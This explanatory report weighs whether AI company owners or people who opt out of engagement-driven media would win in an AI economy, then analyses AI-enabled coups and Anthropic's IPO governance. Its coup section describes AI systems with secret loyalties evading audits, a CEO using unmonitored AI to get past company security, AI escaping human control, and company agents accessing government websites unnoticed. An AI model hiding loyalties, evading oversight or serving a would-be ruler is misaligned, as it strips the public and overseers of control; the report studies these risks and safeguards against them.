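# Who would come out ahead in an AI-driven economy: the owners of AI companies or people who opt out of engagement-driven life

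## What it would mean to win in an AI-driven economy

In an AI-driven economy, AI systems do most of the work that people now do for pay. No country has such an economy yet, but many people who build AI expect one, and they disagree about who would do well in it.

Most adults live on wages. Economists split national income into a labor share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the labor share at roughly 60%, about where it has stood for centuries. If machines did the work, most of the labor share could go to people other than workers. This might cause an economic sort, which is a division of people into lasting groups with unequal wealth, power or prospects.

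One forecast is that the few people who own or run the leading AI companies will win, and everyone else will live under decisions they never agreed to. A competing forecast is that the winners will be people who turn away from media built to hold their attention, and who save, raise families and plan decades ahead.

### The "permanent underclass"

The first forecast spread in 2025 and 2026 as a half-joke about escaping the "permanent underclass". Jasmine Sun's essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (first published in The New York Times, April 30, 2026) traced the term "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers left behind by postwar automation. In the new version, people have a few years to build wealth before AI and robots can replace all human labor, after which everyone stays in the class they are in.

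The reasoning starts with the few companies that can afford to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. As these companies' models take over whole jobs, money that employers used to pay in wages goes to the owners of models and compute. Workers lose bargaining power, and then they lose their wages and the chance to move up by saving. Fernando Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026) describes the end point as a society where all income comes from capital or welfare, and where learning a skill no longer changes anyone's position.

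That argument leads only to inequality. To conclude that people could be ruled without their consent, it needs another premise, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has supplied. Sun quotes him as saying that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may stop listening to them. In the extreme case, called power concentration, very few people make the decisions that matter for everyone. A company leader might bring this about directly by seizing power with AI systems loyal only to that leader.

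Sun's industry sources were gloomier about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she turned on the microphone. This suggests that the predictions of job loss aren't just salesmanship, even though a company that can replace every worker is worth a lot to investors.

Most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, Sun writes. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) use the term "the alarmed" for people who expect demand for labor to collapse within a few years. They find this view popular among technology executives and investors, though many economists also take it seriously. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks no job is safe in the long run, once AI outperforms people at everything. David Autor of MIT expects new industries to appear, as they have before. In the interview with Patel, Imas cited David Ricardo, who feared two centuries ago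 that machines would leave everybody unemployed. Machines did take the jobs Ricardo knew, but according to Imas, the prime-age employment rate in 2026 is the highest on record apart from 2000, because goods became cheaper and people spent the savings on services that other people provided.

Whether that happens again depends on what people want once machines can make nearly everything. Imas stresses the "relational sector", where a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. In one of his experiments, people bidding real money valued a one-off art print by a human artist far above one by AI, but the human premium shrank when the print was one of 500 copies. If people soon have all the automated goods they want, they will spend more on human services and wages will hold up. Trammell doubts that people will reach that point. He suggested that a Mongolian economist of the distant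 past might have predicted that a rich society would tire of yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Instead people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell thinks the variety of automated goods will most likely keep growing in the same way, though he allows that it could go either way. Nobody has good data on this, as Imas repeatedly complained.

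Economists disagree mainly about scale, speed and permanence. Sun reports that most research supports a fall in workers' bargaining power and in the labor share under mass automation. Even a temporary loss can ruin a career, and Sun quotes the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that "the short run can be a lifetime."

### Self-control as the scarce trait

The second forecast begins with leisure. An engagement-driven product, such as a short-video feed or a girlfriend chatbot, is designed to maximize the time and attention users give it. AI makes such products cheaper to produce and easier to fit to one person's tastes. *AI as Entertainment* (Cody Kommers and Ari Holtzman, 2026) cites early data showing that people, especially the young, already use AI widely for entertainment. The Irish Times' *Is this the way the world ends?* (2026) notes that the commercial companies that make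 AI companions have a reason to manipulate users into spending more time and money.

The idea is that once anyone can have endless entertainment made to order, most people would find it hard to stop and would gradually lose their evenings, their savings and their capacity for long projects. People who can stop would keep all three. Self-control would become scarce, as literacy or land once was, and the few who have it would pull ahead.

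The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave an early version of this argument in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), to explain why humanity has met no aliens. Miller argues that evolved minds pursue cues that used to go along with survival and reproduction, such as sweetness or attractive faces, and that technology gets better at faking these cues faster than minds learn to resist. Most intelligent species therefore amuse themselves to extinction. Lineages that happen to have more self-control survive, and Miller thought he could already see them among religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerists: "Those practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth." The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat describes a similar process of selection in *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*. He argues that virtual substitutes displace courtship, friendship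 and worship because they are easier, even where people get less out of them, and that AI supplies more of these substitutes. In his view, whatever people do not deliberately pass on will disappear.

Economists measure part of this as time preference, which is how strongly a person prefers rewards now to rewards later, and express it as a yearly discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of *r* values $100 in ten years at 100/(1 + *r*)¹⁰ dollars today, which is about $82 at a 2% rate and about $16 at 20%. If both people are offered an investment that turns $50 into $100 over ten years, a return of about 7% a year, the one with the 2% rate buys it and the one with the 20% rate spends the $50 on something else.

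A self-control problem is slightly different from impatience. The person who discounts at 20% may be living exactly as she wishes, whereas someone with a self-control problem means to stop scrolling at ten and is still scrolling at midnight. In the model of *Investment and Self control*, a researcher can hand work to an AI agent but learns less as a result. If she has no self-control problem, access to the AI cannot leave her worse off on average, because she declines it whenever the lost learning would outweigh the benefit. Impatience alone is enough to make someone poorer in the long run, but in this model she becomes worse off by her own standards only if she fails to do what she had planned.

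A group also lasts only if its traits pass from parents to children. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Future-Orientedness* (2025) used a long-running American household survey to compare whether parents said they plan ahead or live from day to day with how much their adult children save. The children seem to inherit at least some of their parents' outlook, but partial inheritance is a weak basis for expecting people who opt out to become a lasting class that comes out ahead. The media analyst Doug Shapiro says that societies often correct themselves, though slowly, so the worst case for AI-made media is not necessarily the most likely.

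But the most patient people may be the owners of social media companies. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them, but prefers to let the wealth compound and have Meta build more data centers. Trammell concluded more generally that whoever never tires of accumulating will save the most and, in the long run, hold most of the wealth. Under that argument, the saver doesn't have to avoid screens, have children or live modestly.

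### Four measures of winning

The two forecasts partly rely on different definitions of winning, so they can seem to conflict more than they do. Winning could mean having the most wealth, well-being, descendants, or control over decisions, and a group can come first on one of these measures and last on another.

A founder who controls a frontier AI company, works every waking hour and has one child would have more control and more money than a family with six children, modest savings and no social media accounts. But if that family belongs to a community of similar families, the community may in time have far more descendants than the founder, provided that the children stay, and its members may well be happier. Each side could therefore conclude that it had won.

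Wealth can mean an absolute amount or a share of the total. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear a future in which oligarchs own galaxies and they own only a moon. The moon's owner would be very rich in absolute terms. But a tiny share of a huge economy may give its owner very little say in how that economy is run, so wealth and control should be assessed separately.

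Counting descendants also separates the two groups less neatly than Miller supposed. Trammell noted that Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, "manages to reproduce fast as well". A few billionaires with many children cannot outnumber a growing community, but they might not need to if technology lets the rich live indefinitely, as Trammell also pointed out.

Owners and abstainers could also be the same people. The Oman Observer's *Thinking is a luxury good* reports that Bill Gates and Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, have both spoken of limiting their children's screen use, and that a Silicon Valley school that restricts devices charges $34,000 a year in the elementary grades. If rich parents are buying restraint for their children, both forecasts could come true, with the same families ahead in each.

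### Three things to opt out of

Opting out of feeds and AI companions requires the least sacrifice. Someone who deletes TikTok gives up entertainment and some contact with friends, but can keep a job, a brokerage account and an AI assistant at the office. The second forecast strictly requires only this ordinary kind of opting out. Even Douthat asks for limits on the virtual and a daily effort to master technology, without demanding that people reject it.

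Refusing AI tools at work is riskier. In her follow-up *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), Sun found that Chinese office workers take AI as a given and compete to use it well, since refusing would only hurt their own prospects. However, Sun's New York Times essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents were not much faster at finishing tasks and understood their own work less when quizzed. This is a reason to use the tools selectively, but anyone who never uses them still has to compete with people who do.

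The third way to opt out is to withdraw from the wider economy. Some young Chinese people practice *tangping*, or "lying flat," which means giving up on a career, working a few hours a day and living cheaply. Sun found them loitering in internet cafés, so people can withdraw from the economy and still spend their time on screens. Lying flat also produces no savings, and it remains a niche choice even in China, where low living costs make it easier than in the United States. Members of a religious community that farms and limits technology are in a different position because they withdraw from parts of the economy together and can rely on one another.

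*The Future Is Weird*, an essay from San Francisco's AI scene, combines the two forecasts. It predicts that a few very small groups will decide humanity's direction, and it advises everyone else to adopt new technology early, but only after learning to close Twitter or TikTok. It also warns that people who refuse basic technology outright face economic and social punishment.

### Other possible winners

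Both forecasts leave out heads of government. Anton Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that the US government could tax AI companies, expropriate them or forbid automation, and that voters who fear becoming an underclass still choose that government. Leicht expects the real losers to be countries with no frontier AI company to tax. Their citizens might grow richer than they are today and still lose nearly all influence. US officeholders could also use the government's power over AI for their own benefit, with or without voters' approval.

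Ordinary shareholders might do well too. Trammell argued that if automation pushes returns high enough, even small savings will buy a great deal. But Patel worried that much of the growth now happens inside private companies that ordinary savers struggle to invest in, and that a typical American's main asset is a house, which contributes little to making AI or robots.

Everyone could win if AI turns out like electricity, which Imas cites as a technology that mostly benefited its users and gave utilities little political power. With social media, the platforms kept the gains. Much depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If they stay only months behind the most advanced models, no company can charge for its lead for long. Governments could also share out the proceeds. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, but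 when Sun asked, it declined to name any specific legislation it supports.

It may also be that no human wins. Borretti describes several futures in which superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual work, pursues goals of its own. Patel suggested a slower route, in which firms with AI inside them compete, those that pursue growth hardest come to dominate, and human tastes gradually stop determining what the economy produces. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the assumption that property rights would survive such a change. If they did not, the founder's shares and the patient family's savings would both be worthless.

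## A company leader seizes power with loyal AI systems

To rule without consent, the leader of an AI company would have to take power from a government that has police, courts and an army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. They consider AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. It would outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

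### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to run their ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so anyone planning a coup has to win over enough of them and keep the rest from interfering. Plotters managed this more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a general who wanted to seize the capital could not count on anyone to follow.

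AI workers that did all these jobs would not need persuading. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A small group with a large AI workforce could run something that big without convincing anyone that it was a good idea, or at least acceptable.

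After the coup, the ruler could use the AI workforce to replace strikers, so strikes would achieve little. Forethought expects that the ruler could eventually replace even close allies, which gives anyone invited to join such a coup a good reason to decline. The owners of AI companies would not win as a group, because one person or a very few would hold power, and the other executives and shareholders would keep their wealth only as long as the ruler let them.

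### Loyalty and access

Forethought names three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

AI systems can become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems and legitimate authority to ask for them, although AI systems will not obey one person by default and there will be pressure to make them follow the law. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. In another, an army facing a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what they should do when the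 two conflict.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden tendency to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. In 2025, developers could already train AI systems to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Adding it to a major product would also have taken a lot of work by people who might reveal it. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI research. Detection methods would improve too, but nobody knows whether they would improve more than methods of concealment. Detection could fail if outside auditors had weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its models.

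Exclusive access matters because people with equally good AI can keep one another in check. Access could narrow as fewer companies can afford to build frontier models. It could also narrow inside each company. A model that is superhuman at hacking is dangerous, so a careful company would let only a few employees use it, likely including the chief executive.

A fictional scenario called Project Prometheus combines the three factors. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test these systems and find nothing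 wrong, because no outside organization has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. Soon the military's drones, tanks and communication networks are all loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves is a government appointee who did not set out to seize power. He got his chance because the government had put all its AI development in one place. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a private chief executive's company automates its own research, then other companies' work, and then manufacturing. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the company's robots build an army of small drones. This route would work even if the military had never bought the company's AI, but it requires the company to become an industrial giant before the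 government acts.

### Takeovers without a coup

A chief executive may not need robots to seize power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which a CEO uses powerful, unmonitored AI assistants to get past his company's security and ends up with successive generations of models that are loyal to him. Customers adopt the models. The government then orders mergers that remove his competitors, while he uses algorithms to manipulate public debate.

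Kastner wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In one of that scenario's two endings, the AI escapes human control. In the other, the government partly nationalizes AI, and the chief executive is only one of several people on the committee that oversees it. A chief executive doesn't become dictator in either ending. Kastner presents the CEO's quiet takeover as one of a few stories that seem about equally likely.

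The plot depends on several assumptions. AI developers must have learned to give AI the goals they intend (solving alignment), but they must still be unable to check what goals a finished system has. One company must be far ahead of all others, and its chief executive must want power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to be sure of giving an AI the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. The chief executive would therefore be relying on a loyalty he cannot verify, and if he is wrong, the AI takes power instead of him. Forethought similarly argues, about coups in general, that a coup relying on AI with hidden goals of its own might succeed for a while, until the AI removes the new ruler.

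A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much, and guessed, with low confidence, that it would multiply the chief executive's odds of success by ten at most. Starting odds of 1 to 999 could then rise to 10 to 999, or about 1%, but odds of 1 to 9 could rise to 10 to 9, slightly better than even. So the objection works only if a company leader has very little chance of ruling the world without secretly loyal AI, a disputed premise that the commenter accepts.

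Hadshar's own scenario for 80,000 Hours is slower. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing to China and puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger get persuasive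 arguments that it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already bias every major decision in their favor.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and might not carry over to AI. In the scenario she described, there are still elections, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

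These quieter stories are harder to stop than a coup, because nobody gives an order that a soldier could refuse, and they are also harder to assess. Apex succeeds because officials rely on a single supplier for years and no rival company, foreign government or suspicious senator with a different AI model exposes the bias. Hadshar also points out that seizing one institution falls far short of controlling everything, since even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions today.

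### How a lead of a few months could decide it

Nearly all of these scenarios require one company or project to be far ahead, and in 2026 none was. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. She thinks a lead this small could still become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

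If a company is *L* months ahead when its AI starts to multiply the speed of research by *s*, then by the time its competitor reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken *s* × *L* months at the old pace. With a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, that is thirty months of progress, roughly the time between the first ChatGPT in late 2022 and the coding agents of mid-2025. A twofold speed-up would give only six months. If both companies then continue at ten times the old pace, the gap stays at thirty months of progress. It grows if each improvement makes the next one come faster, and it shrinks if the leader runs into problems that more AI researchers cannot solve quickly.

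Cotra argues that a large gap between one company's AI and everyone else's would be dangerous because defending against AI increasingly requires AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already depend on AI to find and fix the flaws that AI can discover. If the gap became vast, only the leading company's AI could defend against itself. She says people might have to rely on Anthropic's Claude to protect them from Claude. The military would then depend on the company it most needed protection from. If that company's AI obeyed the chief executive before the chain of command, the AI systems working for the government would in effect be double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

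This scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. 80,000 Hours concedes that the speed-up may never happen, or may end early enough for other companies to catch up. The number of frontier companies could grow if performance starts to depend less on expensive training and more on the compute a model uses while answering. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single leading project, but thinks executives or officials could still exploit their positions if competition were close. The AI Futures Project also says a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if other teams stayed close behind.

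A company also needs compute, and most AI companies do not own enough. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. These figures, usually cited as evidence that power is already concentrated, also mean that the head of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to attempt a takeover largely on computers that belong to other companies, which could switch them off. The head of Google would face less of this risk because Google has its own computing capacity.

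### Staff, soldiers and AI that refuses

An AI company employs many people who understand its models, and some of them would probably object to a plot. At present, a chief executive would need their help to build a model loyal to the executive personally. This protection lasts as long as the company needs human researchers. People would notice if the company replaced them with AI, but it would look like ordinary cost-cutting, and every AI company might do it at about the same time.

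Employees can also overlook what AI systems do. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (James Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier, and that the company had not noticed at the time. The incident involved no plot by an executive, but it shows that a leading company can be unaware of what its own systems are doing, even while people still do much of the work.

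AI systems could refuse to help with a coup. Companies already train models to turn down harmful requests, and Forethought wants them to extend this training to coups. A robot soldier that refused illegal orders would restore a check that human soldiers have provided, and it might be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But this defense depends on who decides how to train the model. Company employees already use versions with few guardrails, and a chief executive could demand one too, arguing that it saves time. AI that refuses is therefore a good defense against outsiders and junior staff, but a weaker one against the person who runs the company.

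The military is another obstacle. Jake Steckler (2026) writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that as a US Army company commander he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and most of it has no internet connection. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the systems that controlled nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

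Steckler argues against the idea that AI will rebel on its own. One of his objections is that the AI would have to want power, which does not apply to a chief executive who already wants it. The physical obstacles apply in both cases. He adds that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but a takeover has to overcome all of them. With five independent obstacles and a 50% chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all five is about 3%. The obstacles are not really independent, since an AI good enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the others, so the true figure would be higher.

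Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects AI to overcome the physical obstacles quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. The floppy disks show how slowly armies change when people manage the change, and Kokotajlo assumes that people no longer would. Even so, AI would need land, metal and electricity to build robots, and a government could see the factories being built. Forethought has a better reply to Steckler, which is that a plotter needs only enough force to keep everyone else from intervening. But a chief executive with a fleet of drones might find that harder than a general would, because most of the army would still be people, who would have no reason to see him as their commander.

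### Why heads of government are the likelier rulers

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a pseudonymous writer for Forethought's newsletter (nonplus, 2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both hold would halve the figure to about 11.5%.

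Routes that involve only an AI company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. According to nonplus, the main reason is that a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and stop it. In June 2026, for example, the US government took two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. A president doesn't face this obstacle. He already commands the armed forces and can demand access to the best AI on national security grounds. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, similarly predicted that the government would partly or fully nationalize AI companies before any of them could overpower it.

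The two largest routes in the estimate are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The second could still leave a chief executive among the 25. An executive's best chance of ruling may therefore be as a president's partner, but a partner who controls no army is easy to discard once the president has the AI.

According to nonplus, these numbers come from a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. No better method is available, because nobody has ever held power with the help of superintelligence and past coups are a poor guide to it. Still, breaking a guess into parts lets other people see where they disagree. For example, someone who trusts governments less to notice a dangerous company can raise the 8% without changing the other estimates.

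Few people have worked on the question, and many of them know one another. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working to reduce this risk. Hadshar helped write Forethought's study, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and gave the interview about oligarchs, so these three sources represent one line of thinking rather than independent findings. The ranking of rulers is more convincing than the percentages because it follows from the observable fact that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

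### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought wants AI companies and governments to agree on rules before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI. They would also prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, and require armies to buy AI from several independent developers. Such rules are difficult to write because each side in a constitutional crisis says that the law supports it, and it is unclear whom a law-abiding robot should then obey. Officers may not want weapons that question their orders. Strict rules would also make AI less useful, giving a power-hungry leader a plausible excuse to drop them.

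The rules need enforcement through independent audits for hidden loyalties, logs of how people inside the company use its models, and security that holds even against senior executives. But early steps toward a takeover can look like normal business. For example, lobbying is legal, and finding a security flaw is the first step in fixing it. A suspicious pattern might show up only across many conversations, and a company may not want to give outsiders the access needed to find it.

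Forethought also wants many people to have powerful AI, ideally the whole public. Where that is too dangerous, it wants access for at least staff across the company, the company's auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. A legislator with an AI adviser as good as the president's is harder to fool. But every extra person with access to superhuman hacking tools could misuse or leak them.

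Forethought accepts that a leader set on taking power could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help. A government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many potential dictators are also probably opportunists who would seize power if the chance arose but would not spend years dismantling audits to get it. Since no leader can be sure of winning, even ambitious people have a reason to support rules that bind everyone.

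Cotra considered an obvious remedy, keeping several companies at the same level, but thought that it would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two other measures. One is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself and give everyone else something to defend themselves with. But it would also put the most dangerous models on the market as soon as the company began to use them, including models that a careful company would have held back. Buyers would still not be equal to the seller, since a company with a hundred times as much compute can run a hundred times as many copies.

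Cotra's other measure is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. This directly addresses a disloyal chief executive but does less to stop a head of government, who can often change the law or appoint the people who interpret it. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, the measure leaves most of the problem in place. Nate Sharpe, another commenter on Cotra's essay, asked whether it would be simpler to prevent AI from matching human researchers. That would avoid all of these trade-offs, but every leading company and country would have to hold back together.

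Both of Cotra's measures require an outside body that can check whether companies comply. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the document recommends internal controls, leaves audits to each company's own board, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Whether such an audit could restrain a chief executive depends on who appoints the board.

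## Anthropic's stock market listing and who controls the leading AI companies

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic appoints most of the company's board. The details are public because Anthropic had to disclose who owns and controls it before first selling shares on the stock market in November 2026. The sale made several thousand people very rich, but few of them have much say in how the company is run.

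### What the listing raised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket and AI company SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic (2026) reports a higher final figure of $93.5 billion from the public offering, because the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Nearly all of the money went to the company itself. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip and cloud companies privately bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, which brought the total to $119.5 billion.

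Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of public trading. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported that this made the company one of the world's most valuable listed companies. The price fell 8.5% the next day.

The public bought only about 7% of Anthropic. This estimate compares the 1.127 billion shares in the offering with the 846.8 million that Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund, which are about 5% of the company. Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). That is at most about 225 million shares in total, less than the roughly 240 million that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns.

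### How rich it made the staff

On the evening of the first trading day, Steven Rattner, who ran President Obama's auto industry task force, posted a bar chart that spread widely. According to Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026), it compared the $433 billion in stakes held by about 5,300 Anthropic founders and employees with the $432 billion combined net worth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families.

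The $433 billion is consistent with other figures. Seven founders with 240 million shares each would have had about $163 billion at the closing price, the same figure as in Rattner's chart. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, reports that the other employees averaged more than $44 million at the offering price. Their combined shares would have been worth roughly $270 billion at the closing price, which brings the sum to within a few billion dollars of Rattner's total.

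The staff were ahead for only a day, because Friday's fall cut their stakes to about $396 billion, below the households' total. Fore's later estimate of $350 billion, at a share price of about $88, looks too low, since the price had fallen by less than a tenth.

Cooke (2026), in *Why Anthropic's '45 Million Families' Wealth Stat Misleads*, calls the comparison meaningless because it would work for anyone whose net worth is not negative. Cooke writes that, by the same method, Senator Bernie Sanders, with an estimated $1 million to $3 million, has more wealth than 38 million American families combined. The poorest households' debts cancel out their savings, so their combined wealth stays near zero however many of them one adds. If Cooke's and Rattner's figures are both right, nearly all of the $432 billion belongs to the roughly seven million families at the top of the poorest third, who have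 about $60,000 each.

So the comparison mostly reflects how little the poorest third own. Total household wealth is a better benchmark. Rattner's *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (2026) puts the wealth of the richest 1% of households at $60 trillion, or 32.5% of the total, which implies a total of about $185 trillion. The Anthropic stakes were about 0.2% of that. This is an enormous amount for 5,300 people, but far too little for them to dominate the economy through ownership alone.

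Wealth among Anthropic's staff depends heavily on when they joined. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes estimates by Andrew Benson that assume a company value of $2 trillion. The roughly 1,360 people hired in 2025 would average $70 million to $95 million each, and the 3,000 or so hired in 2026 would average $10 million to $20 million, about a fifth as much. After the second day of trading, the company was worth about 80% of what Benson assumed, counting all employee options, so the real amounts were about a fifth lower. People who worry about a permanent underclass fear that the chance to build wealth is disappearing in this way, although the people hired in 2026 would still be rich.

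### The founders' share and the trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes five classes of stock. Investors on the Nasdaq buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Two other classes have a single share each, and the holders of those two shares decide nearly everything.

The first, called Class F, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. It pays nothing, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, so the founders win every such vote if they agree. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote."

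The founders can lose this control in two ways. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A votes, which gives ordinary shareholders a say. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave for that to happen, for example through retirement, death or a falling-out.

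Selling or giving away stock would not end the founders' control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say in the controlling vote. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a total of about $130 billion at the first-day closing price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written that the thing to worry about is wealth concentration "that will break society". The pledge is a serious response to that worry, but if the founders honor it, they will give up most of their wealth while voting control stays as concentrated as before.

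The second special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders normally choose the other directors through their own share. The trust has four trustees and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

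It is hard to judge how much the trust could restrain the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing the trust is not public. According to the same post, in early October, before the listing, the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the other three directors and could break ties, so he would have decided any matter on which the trust's directors opposed the other three. The trust could have gained a majority by filling its fourth seat.

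Employees also have a vote on certain limited matters through their Class E stock, which pays nothing. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The trust is therefore strongest when the founders have lost the employees' support.

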